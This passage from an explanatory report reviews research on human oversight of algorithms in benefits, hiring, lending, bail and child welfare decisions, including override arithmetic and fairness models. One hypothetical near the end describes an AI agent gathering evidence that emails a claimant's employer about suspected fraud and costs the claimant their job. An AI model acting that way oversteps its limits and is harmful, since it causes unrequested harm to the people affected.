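When students could not adjust the algorithm's estimates, they chose to use them 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimates raised this by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to change them by less when they did, which is the opposite of what a safeguard against serious errors should do.

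A duty to provide human oversight could therefore lead people to use an algorithm more while making its results worse. It is uncertain how far this applies to workplaces. The students had no special skill at predicting maths scores and could not find out anything missing from the profile. A caseworker who can ring a landlord for missing information is in a stronger position.

### Hiring and lending

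The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or to lend to.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who, earlier in 2023, had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, or if the person they lent to had repaid more. Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality among its inputs, or from a "fair" AI that left both out.

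| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid, professionals' choices | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Lending: points repaid, AI's recommendations | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved, professionals' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved, AI's recommendations | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

The professionals did no better with an AI than without one, and they would have earned more by always following it. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, so excessive trust does not explain why the AI failed to help.

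The experiment probably overstates the AI's lead, however. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the researchers trained their models on all 528 applicants and kept none back for a separate test. The professionals were therefore choosing among people whose results the models had already used. The task was also an odd one for experts, who chose no better than chance without an AI, so the experiment shows how people oversee an algorithm when their own judgment adds nothing. Following the fair hiring AI also brought little benefit, since its picks solved 61.2 sums and the average applicant solved 61.

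The experiment is more informative about discrimination. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the professionals who used it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those professionals still followed it as often as others followed the fair AI, and Italians fared worse as a result.

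The generic AI's effect on gender bias is less clear, because Gaudeul and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their summary and the conference paper, the AI turned the preference for women into a bias against them. In the report's detailed analysis, it only reduced the existing discrimination against men. Both accounts say the AI moved choices towards men, but they differ on whether it moved them past equal treatment.

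On the second account, a biased AI made the final decisions more even-handed between men and women because its bias was opposite to its users' bias. A test of the algorithm alone would have found only the bias. The fair AI would have passed that test, but the professionals who used it still preferred Germans, although their preference for women shrank. Their own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one. In later interviews, participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and some asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

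### Judges with risk scores

Courts provide evidence from decisions with real consequences. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new offence or commit a violent one. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation. Researchers arranged for the judge to see the PSA's output in a random half of cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues first analysed the results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They believed this was the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in practice.

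It is hard to tell whether the scores helped, because bail can hide the judge's mistakes. The error is visible when the judge releases someone who then commits an offence, but if the judge sets bail for someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody can observe what that person would have done on a signature bond.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way round this. The idea is easiest to see as a subtraction:

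unnecessary bail decisions = all arrestees who would have caused no trouble − those of them whom the judge released

Court records give the number released. The total number who would have caused no trouble is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same, on average, in cases with the PSA and cases without it. When the researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's, the unknown total cancels out. They can then tell whether the PSA changed how often the judge was wrong, though not how often the judge was wrong in either group. The method works only if the arrestee doesn't learn whether the judge saw the PSA, since knowing might affect the arrestee's behaviour.

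The analysis covered 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial. Seeing the PSA raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from 70% to 76% of cases. But the share of people who faced cash bail stayed at about a quarter, and the rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly for any of the three risks.

The algorithm never decided a case alone in the trial, so for that comparison the researchers could only calculate the range of results consistent with the data, but the range was narrow enough to be useful. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Following the PSA every time would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail and, for violent offences, a higher overall error rate.

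In this court, judges who saw the algorithm's recommendations made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone, but not measurably better or worse ones than judges who didn't see them. The trial supports human oversight of the PSA but gives the county little reason to use it. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the best policy would show the PSA to the judge only in extreme cases, and that this would reduce wrong decisions on new offences by only one percentage point.

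The judge's advantage depends partly on how heavily one weighs unnecessary bail against the harm it is meant to prevent. For violent crime, the judge is the better choice if one unnecessary bail decision counts at least about a third as much as one missed offence. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge only if unnecessary bail counts at least about 1.6 times as much as a missed date. Below those levels, the data are inconclusive.

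Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is now mainly of historical interest, but a stronger model would still have only the same few facts about each arrestee.

Studies of other American courts lack random assignment and are less favorable to judges. Green reports that judges in several places often override recommendations to release people, and so detain more of them. Judges also tend to treat Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score, so introducing risk scores widened racial gaps in pretrial detention. For these findings he cites, among others, Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky and Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's research on sentencing in Virginia.

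Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that risk scores reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. Such leniency is a mistake only if a sentence should depend on risk alone. Many judges think a young person is less to blame for the same act, but their leniency will count as an error in a study that measures predictions.

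*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) looked only at bail cases in which judges overrode an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in these cases, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

These findings are compatible with those from Dane County, where the judge's departures from the PSA were usually to release someone, and the PSA tended to err by recommending bail. Where a tool recommends release and judges override it to detain people, the same freedom does harm. A rule that guarantees judges the power to override an algorithm permits both kinds of override.

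### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best-known favourable evidence comes from Allegheny County, where child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared staff decisions with both the score shown and the correct score. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green, who is generally sceptical of human oversight, accepts that staff overrode many errors.

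The screeners were handling real calls at an agency, and nobody had told them to expect faulty scores. Unlike the students and the hiring professionals, they had information that the tool lacked, because they knew what the caller had said and the tool worked from administrative records. They also needed a supervisor's approval, which makes their situation similar to Hilltop's. Their case suggests that this requirement need not stop staff from resisting an algorithm if they have good grounds and the supervisor listens.

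The study's admirers sometimes overlook that it used the corrected score as its yardstick, and that score is itself only an estimate of risk. The study shows that staff noticed when the tool was malfunctioning, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that staff and the tool together made better decisions about children than either would have made alone.

According to Green, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. An officer comparing a face in a crowd with a photograph has little to go on except the resemblance that produced the match.

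### When people helped

Independent information seems to be the most important condition. It would explain why Allegheny's screeners resisted bad scores while Zurich's students missed bad estimates. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also found that the judges who beat the algorithm were more likely to use relevant facts it did not have. But the studies differ in many other ways, and none of them varied only the overseers' information.

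People also helped when they were better at the task than the algorithm, as with the bird photographs. This condition will become harder to meet as AI improves. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. The doctors would have to catch the tool's few errors without overruling its many correct answers. This is Bainbridge's "impossible task" again, and the 2024 review found losses when the algorithm was better than the person.

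People and algorithms may decide better together if each does a different part of the task. In most experiments, both make the whole decision and the person then chooses between the two answers. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review divided the work. Those three showed a gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone, but with so few experiments the true effect could easily be zero or negative. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other respects, so they treat the finding as something for further research to test. If it is confirmed, laws that require a person to confirm each output prescribe one of the less promising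 ways to combine people and algorithms. A benefits agency might do better to have its program compare records while caseworkers contact employers and landlords. It would have to test that arrangement too, because policymakers fall into the MABA-MABA trap by assuming that a division of labour will work because it seems sensible.

In the 2026 review, people recruited from online platforms for small paid tasks gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may understate what professionals would gain. The review also linked explanations from the AI to larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 review found that explanations made no difference.

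Laboratory tasks differ from office work in ways that make human overseers look worse in some respects and better in others. Participants usually see the same information as the algorithm and choose from a fixed list of answers. They cannot order another scan, ring an employer or ask the affected person a question, so experiments leave out much of what makes Riverside's 90 minutes useful. But participants also seldom have a queue of 25 files or a supervisor who rejects half their requests, and those pressures would probably make them worse overseers. Most experiments are too short to show whether people lose skills after years of working with an algorithm. Vaccaro and colleagues add that the tasks researchers choose to study may not resemble those in real workplaces.

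## Why can a good algorithm lead to worse decisions in a person's hands?

When an algorithm is accurate, an overseer with the power to override it has few errors to correct and many correct outputs that they could overrule by mistake, so even careful review can add errors.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a program decides whether to pay or stop each of 10,000 benefit claims, and caseworkers check every decision. Let e be the program's error rate, c the share of its wrong outputs that the caseworkers correct, and f the share of its right outputs that they wrongly override. The program gets a share e of the claims wrong. The caseworkers remove ce of these errors and add f(1 − e) new ones, so

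joint error = e − ce + f(1 − e)

Review therefore helps only if ce is greater than f(1 − e).

With an error rate of 5%, the program gets 500 claims wrong and 9,500 right. Caseworkers who catch 40% of the errors correct 200. If they also overrule 3% of the right outputs, they add 285 errors, and the total rises from 500 to 585. If they overrule only 1%, they add 95, and the total falls to 395. They break even if they overrule 200 of the 9,500 right outputs, or about 2.1%.

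| Program's errors | c | f | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40% | 3% | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 500 | 40% | 1% | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| 100 | 40% | 1% | 40 | 99 | 159 |
| 400 | 10% | 1% | 40 | 96 | 456 |

In the third row, the agency has bought a better program with an error rate of 1%. The same caseworkers, who used to improve on the program's results, now make them worse. To break even, they would have to overrule no more than about 0.4% of its right outputs. To improve on a program's results, overseers must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one when the error rate is 5%, and more than 99 times as likely when it is 1%.

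The agency still gains from the better program, since final errors fall from 395 to 159. In the last row, the program has improved only slightly, from 500 errors to 400, but the caseworkers have come to trust it and now catch one error in ten, so the final decisions are worse than before the upgrade.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) applies the same accounting to a different problem, when to overrule the most common of several answers. It calculates the change in accuracy by taking the share of overrides that correct a wrong answer, subtracting the share that replace a right answer with a wrong one, and multiplying the result by the share of cases overridden. For a yes-or-no decision, overriding therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. In the table, 41% of overrides are correct in the first row and 68% in the second.

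How often people agree with an algorithm is a poor measure of how good their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and whose users follow it two-thirds of the time. If they override exactly the wrong outputs, every final decision is correct. If they override only right outputs, a third of the final decisions are correct. Researchers call the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones "appropriate reliance", which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes from complying with an accurate system.

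The formula assumes that each case has one right answer, that there are only two options, and that overseers review every output. With more options, an override can replace one wrong answer with another. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, and each row takes c and f as given. Both rates will probably shift when the program changes, so an agency can't use last year's rates to predict the effect of an upgrade.

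Some overseers can tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found among Allegheny County's child welfare screeners. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases caught most of an AI's mistakes, and compared with working alone, they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. But the AI did better than the reviewers on every requirement they checked.

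### When one error does more harm

Riverside's caseworkers clear 80% of wrongly flagged claims and 10% of correctly flagged ones, so they greatly improve on a program whose flags are mostly wrong. Suppose the agency replaces it with a program whose flags are 95% correct, and the caseworkers keep the same habits. Of every 1,000 flags, they would correct 40 of the 50 wrong ones but also clear 95 fraudulent claims. That leaves 105 errors, compared with 50 for the program alone. Hilltop, which is overloaded and lets nearly every flag stand, would make about 57.

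Yet Riverside now stops only 10 honest claims, while Hilltop stops 45. If stopping an honest claim does more than about 2.4 times the harm of paying a fraudulent one, Riverside's review is worth having despite its higher error count. Below that ratio, the agency would do better without the review. A regulator therefore needs separate values of c and f for wrongful stops and wrongful payments, and must decide how much each kind of error matters.

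Unequal harms also change what counts as a good override. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, set out the standard rule for such choices. Applied to benefits, it tells a caseworker to stop a payment only if the probability of fraud exceeds

harm of a wrongful stop ÷ (harm of a wrongful stop + harm of a wrongful payment)

If wrongly stopping a payment is four times as harmful as wrongly making one, a caseworker should stop a payment only when the probability of fraud is above 80%. A caseworker who is 70% sure of fraud should therefore pay, even though that decision will count as an error seven times out of ten if decisions are scored only on accuracy.

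McLaughlin and Spiess add that people may treat a recommendation as a default and expect trouble if they depart from it and are wrong. Suppose wrongly holding a payment and wrongly releasing one each do one unit of harm, but a caseworker who releases a flagged payment that proves fraudulent also suffers two units of blame. The caseworker will then release a flagged payment only if they are at least 75% sure the claim is honest, whereas 50% would be enough without the blame, so much of what they know about the claimant won't affect the decision.

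### How a pair can beat both its parts

Complementarity, called "synergy" in Vaccaro's reviews, means that a person and an algorithm together decide better than either would alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) illustrates what it requires with three scenarios in which a doctor sees two equally common kinds of patient. In each scenario, the doctor's average loss, a measure of error, is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.50. The paired figures below are for the first and second kinds of patient.

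| Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on the doctor's judgment | Average loss together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 90% and 10% | 0.79 |
| 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 25% and 75% | 0.53 |
| 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 25% and 75% | 0.45 |

In the top row, the doctor relies on their own judgment for the patients they misjudge most, and the pair does worse than either alone. In the middle row, the doctor mostly relies on whichever of the two is better, but the pair still does worse than the algorithm alone. In the bottom row, the doctor is no better at choosing when to rely on the algorithm, but the doctor's and the algorithm's strengths differ more, and the pair does better than either alone.

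The gain is uneven, however. The loss for patients of the second kind rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair. In the model, the pair can beat the algorithm only if the doctor judges some patients better than the algorithm does, and those patients do worse with the pair than with the doctor alone unless the doctor ignores the algorithm completely in their cases.

A person and an algorithm are most likely to have different strengths if they have different information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of assistance as the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge minus the loss from the person misusing it. In the paper's example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly suspect 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined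 a patient and suspects the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both suspect it on independent evidence, the probability is 83%.

Now suppose that the doctor and the AI rely on the same X-ray and always reach the same conclusion. Their agreement adds no information, so the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the AI's answer for an independent second opinion will believe it is 83%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. It can make people decide worse with an informative AI than without one, which would never happen to a perfectly rational user.

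In the model, the outcome depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. A user who ignores this overlap still gains from the AI if it is below one-half, but is harmed by a weak AI if it is above one-half. Suppose the person's own evidence is worth as much as their background knowledge. With an overlap of two-thirds, the person and AI together outperform either alone only if the AI's evidence is worth between about 0.67 and 1.1 times the person's. With an overlap above three-quarters, they never do. If the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI eventually does better alone than with a person at any overlap above zero. These thresholds depend on a stylised model, and nobody can yet readily measure the overlap in a real office. But the model explains why giving caseworkers time to ring a landlord might help more than giving them a second look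 at the program's data.

Human and AI errors can also coincide when the two have different information. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies users who don't know exactly how accurate their AI is. A cautious user is guaranteed to gain from the AI if its errors tend to go in the opposite direction to the user's and it has at least some minimum connection with the truth. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate user. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models from 2025 and found that the errors were positively correlated, at 0.96 on general forecasting questions and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. They also tried prompts that asked the AI to look for what people miss, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation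 negative.

### Knowing whom to trust

Avoidable mistakes can remain even if the program displays its confidence and the caseworker defers to it whenever it is more certain than they are. Suppose the program gives 100 claims a 90% chance of fraud, and 90 of them are fraudulent. A caseworker thinks ten of the 100 are honest, but is only 60% sure. Deferring to the program means stopping all ten, even though these could be exactly the ten honest claims. The caseworker's 60% can still be accurate on average if they are wrong often enough about other claims.

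*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this problem is general. It assumes that the person and the algorithm are both calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. Any fixed rule for turning their two probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will then sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule in effect always follows the same one. The theorem doesn't show that such failures are common, only that calibration isn't enough to rule them out. To rule them out, a designer needs some guarantee that the two parties' errors are independent, or records of both parties' judgments on the same cases together with the true outcomes.

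The theorem leaves one exception, in which one party makes all the decisions and the other overrides only when certain, as when a caseworker holds a document that proves the claimant's income. In the override formula, f is then zero, so any correction is a net gain. But c may also be small, and the arrangement fails if people feel certain when they are wrong.

### Designing advice for its user

If overseers have information of their own, the best advice for them may differ from the algorithm's best guess. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested this in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* with 1,083 people who each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had data only on the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good hires, so participants needed no help with them.

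The most accurate algorithm recommended hiring applicants with personality type E, because at least half of them were good. A second algorithm left the engineers out of its calculation. Fewer than half of the remaining type E applicants were good, so it recommended rejecting type E. The two algorithms gave the same advice on every other type.

| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
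| Most accurate algorithm | 76.2% |
| Algorithm that ignored engineers | 81.6% |
| Most accurate algorithm, silent in some uncertain cases | 78.8% |
| Algorithm that ignored engineers, silent in some uncertain cases | 80.1% |

No algorithm with the same information could have exceeded 76% alone. The results in the last three rows all exceed both that figure and the unaided participants' result, so they show complementarity. Participants departed from the second algorithm's advice more often than from the first's (26% of cases against 20%), and they did better with the second.

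The experiment was an easy case because its designers knew exactly what participants knew, and participants saw an explanation of the algorithm and a chart of all the applicants. The second algorithm works only if people ignore its advice on engineers. An office with Hilltop's caseload might follow that advice and reject good engineers. Advice that people must override in the right cases is risky where they lack the time or authority to do so.

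An algorithm's recommendation can mislead people as much as it helps them, so one option is to withhold it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people checking facts, the forms of AI assistance that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain.

### Why a blind score can widen a gap

Regulators often try to make an algorithm fair by removing protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, from its inputs. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that removing them can make decisions less fair when a person with biased beliefs interprets the score.

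In a hypothetical example, claimants in groups A and B are alike in every recorded respect except their group. On a 100-point scale of fraud risk, the true averages are 52 for group A and 48 for group B, but a caseworker believes they are 64 and 44. The agency can supply either a blind score, which averages the two groups and shows 50 for everyone, or a group-aware score, which shows 52 for group A and 48 for group B. The caseworker gives the score three-quarters of the weight and their earlier belief one-quarter.

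| Who estimates the risk | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind score alone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Group-aware score alone | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| Caseworker alone | 64 | 44 | 20 |
| Caseworker with blind score | 61 | 41 | 20 |
| Caseworker with group-aware score | 55 | 47 | 8 |

With the blind score, the caseworker learns that claimants are less risky overall than they thought and lowers the average estimate from 54 to 51. Because the score contains no information about the difference between the groups, the caseworker lowers both groups' estimates equally and keeps the exaggerated gap. The group-aware score directly contradicts the caseworker's belief about the gap. If the office stops payments when the caseworker's estimate is above 60 points, the caseworker stops group A's claims with the blind score and neither group's with the group-aware score. But an audit of the scores alone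 would favor the blind score, because only the group-aware score has a gap between the groups.

The reversal requires a caseworker who can see which group a claimant belongs to, exaggerates the difference between groups, and is willing to learn. A better score won't correct a caseworker who dislikes group A or whose belief no data can shift. The model also assumes unbiased data. If past investigators looked harder for fraud in group A, a group-aware score may pass on their bias. The model also leaves out legal and ethical reasons to exclude such group characteristics from the score.

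Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people estimated others' maths scores. Its preliminary results only partly support the model. Women had done better than men on the test, but participants who saw averages that ignored gender rated men higher overall. Showing separate averages for men and women removed this gap. Among men and women of similar age and education, however, participants rated both about equally when the averages ignored gender, and rated women higher when the averages were separate.

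Disparities can also grow when people follow a fair algorithm for one group and ignore it for another. Suppose caseworkers alone would pay 80% of honest claims from group A and 90% from group B, and a program would pay 95% in both. If they follow it only for group B, the gap grows from 10 points to 15. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) works out which algorithms are safe from this. For each type of case, the algorithm must be at least as generous as the person to the group the person treats worse, and no more generous than the person to the other group. Its overall gap must also be no larger than the person's. A program that pays 85% of honest claims in both groups would qualify, but it would refuse more honest people than the first program. Ge and colleagues prove that sometimes no algorithm can be fair by itself, safe from selective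 use, and more accurate than the person.

They also simulated several algorithms with sentencing data from 170 Virginia judges, assuming the judges would follow new advice in the same pattern as they had followed an earlier tool's. An algorithm that was fair by itself reduced disparities on average but increased them for 14% of the judges. The version designed to withstand selective use increased them for only two judges, and by a negligible amount.

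### What an audit of the algorithm can establish

When a person makes the decision, testing the algorithm alone measures only its error rate, e. This rate determines how much more likely overseers must be to override a wrong output than a right one for their review to reduce errors. If a provider reports an error rate of 1%, the agency's staff must be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. The agency can then ask whether its staff know, or can find out, anything that makes this plausible.

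Checking whether overseers meet this standard requires estimates of c and f from their actual decisions, which an audit of the algorithm's outputs can't provide. Such an audit is also an unreliable basis for choosing between two products. The most accurate hiring algorithm led to worse decisions than its rival, and the score with no gap between groups left the caseworker's bias intact. In her ECGI essay, Gillis concludes that impact assessments and monitoring should cover the whole decision-making system. The arithmetic suggests that an agency should repeat them after each substantial upgrade, even one that plainly improves the algorithm, because overseers who were worth having before the upgrade may not be worth having afterward.

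## What do overseers not know, and why can they not foresee failures?

To improve on an accurate program, overseers must override its wrong outputs far more readily than its right ones, so they need some way to tell the two apart. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, make knowledge one of four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. They also need the self-control to choose an action and carry it through, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

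Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument, without testing them, and deliberately leave open how much knowledge is enough. It matters a lot whether a person checking an algorithm knows only that it makes mistakes or can also tell when it is making one. A caseworker in the invented benefits agency may know that three out of five flags are wrong and still not know whether the one on the screen is.

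### Who knows what about a flag

Suppose a hotel chain employs many claimants near both offices and switches from monthly to fortnightly pay. The agency's program was trained on claims with monthly payslips, so it counts two payslips in a month as two jobs and flags the hotels' cleaners for hiding a second job.

| | Knows | Does not know | What therefore goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The program counts payslips, and its training data held almost no fortnightly pay | The hotels have changed their payroll | The program is handling claims unlike those it learned from |
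| Agency | Many local claimants work at the hotels | How the program detects a second job | A weakness the provider could have described affects a large local group |
| Caseworker | Both payslips in the file name the same employer | Why the program flagged the claim | The program has misread the file |
| Claimant | They have one job | What the agency suspects | The agency is acting on a false fact |

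Each row contains a knowledge asymmetry, a gap between what one party knows and what another needs to know. Together, the four parties know enough to correct the mistake, but they don't share what they know, for ordinary reasons. The provider may treat the program's workings as a trade secret. Privacy law may stop the agency from sending whole files to the provider. The caseworker sees a score on the screen but no reason for it, and the claimant learns from a letter only that the payment has stopped.

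### Why full disclosure would not make failures predictable

Caseworkers would struggle to predict where the program will fail even if the provider published its code, training data and test results, partly because its mistakes do not resemble a person's. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter. People would sort junk mail by topic, such as fake bank messages or drug adverts, whereas the software learns how often certain words appear, so its errors depend on word counts. Someone checking a new colleague's work looks hardest at the difficult files, because people go wrong there, but a program can fail on a file that looks simple, like that of a cleaner with one job and two payslips.

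Single cases also reveal little about patterns. Suppose the new payslips cause 30 wrong flags a month in each office. Each of Riverside's ten caseworkers receives about three of them and may discover that all three claimants are honest. But 60% of all flags fall on honest claims, so three honest hotel workers in a row would turn up by chance about 22% of the time, which is too often to seem odd. Each of Hilltop's two caseworkers receives 15. A run of 15 honest claimants would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 times, but with 18 minutes for each flag, the caseworkers seldom find out that a claimant is honest.

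An agency also tends to hear about a wrongful stop only when the claimant challenges it. Hilltop stops 935 payments a month, 540 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the wronged claimants appeals and wins, the agency will record 54 errors, or about 6% of stops, when 58% were actually wrong. Selbst points out that in medicine, some errors never come to light. If an AI recommends a treatment for a particular patient and the patient gets worse, nobody can find out how that patient would have done on a different treatment.

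Even when a provider reports its tests truthfully, the results may not hold in another place or at a later time. Suppose a program catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one claim in ten is fraudulent, 64% of the program's flags are correct. If only one in fifty is fraudulent, that falls to 25%. Performance can also change in one place, either over time, which engineers call model drift, or suddenly after a software update. Caseworkers who have learned to distrust flags for a second job may keep clearing them after the provider has fixed the payslip problem, even though most of those flags are now correct.

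### Can an overseer foresee a particular error?

Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, bases an argument about negligence on difficulties like these. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, which rests on the assumption that more care would have prevented the harm. Some AI copies human abilities. A self-driving car has to recognise a bus, for instance, and anyone watching can see when it fails. But tools that advise people are often meant to find patterns that people cannot. A doctor who receives an unexpected diagnosis from such a tool has no principled way to decide whether to believe it, and if doctors could reliably second-guess the tool, they would have much less use for it. The doctor may learn that the decision was wrong only after the patient is harmed.

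Selbst concludes that if it was reasonable for a doctor to use the tool, it cannot be unreasonable for the doctor to miss an error that no human could detect. A court that still held the doctor liable would be imposing strict liability, which does not depend on fault.

His claim, which is narrower than the common complaint that AI is unpredictable, is that a doctor using a diagnostic tool cannot foresee which diagnosis will be wrong. He accepts that anyone can foresee that the tool will sometimes be wrong, who will suffer, and roughly how. He also allows for exceptions. Some models are simple enough for a specialist to spot a foolish rule, and a catalogue of past errors can make mysterious failures familiar. At Duke University's hospitals, staff who worked with a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gradually developed new expertise and intuitions about it.

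How far the argument holds depends on what the overseer can check. It is strongest for a judge with a risk score, because the judge cannot check whether a defendant will offend next year. It is much weaker for a caseworker with a flag about a second job, which is a present fact that the employer can confirm or deny. Allegheny County's child welfare screeners, who knew what callers had told them, resisted many faulty scores. Hilltop's caseworkers could detect many of the program's errors if they had the time, so they miss errors mainly because of how the agency has organised the work.

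The argument is also about individual users and individual errors. Hilltop's manager can't name the next honest claimant who will lose their rent money, but can predict that about 540 will this month. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) argues that we misplace responsibility if we let developers of autonomous AI agents excuse a harm as unforeseeable because it came about in a novel or obscure way. This is compatible with Selbst's view of users, because the same error can be unforeseeable to the person at the desk and foreseeable, as a rate, to the organisations that built and installed the program, though that doesn't settle who should pay for it.

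Selbst's premise that the kinds of harm would stay familiar is now dated. He based it on each tool doing a single job, and he expected this to change if AI became more autonomous and could do more things. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) examines agents that plan several steps ahead and use other software. These agents can cause harm in ways that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. For example, an agent that gathers evidence for a caseworker might email a claimant's employer about suspected fraud, and the claimant might lose their job as a result. Few caseworkers would think to guard against that when checking a fraud score.

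### The Loomis warning

When judges cannot check a score, a court can at least warn them about it, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *Loomis*. Loomis objected that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because the company kept its method secret. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report. That would let a defendant correct a wrong number of past arrests, but not a badly weighted formula. Judges could not see the formula either, because the company kept it secret.

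In *State v. Loomis*, the court ordered that any presentence report containing a COMPAS score must carry warnings for the judge. These state that the company has withheld how it weighs the factors, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change. The *Harvard Law Review*'s 2017 comment on the case counts a fifth warning, that the scores rest on group data and so can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.

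These five points are sensible things to tell a judge. They describe what the provider, the state and the judge did not know or would not disclose. But they don't help the judge decide whether the score in this report is too high, too low or about right. The state's corrections department had a similar problem. It predicted that its staff would disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases, but it could not tell from that rate which cases those would be.

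Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases in which it was known whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not their decisions about bail. Participants also got no better at identifying which defendants went on to reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language and adding that the tool's accuracy was low made essentially no difference.

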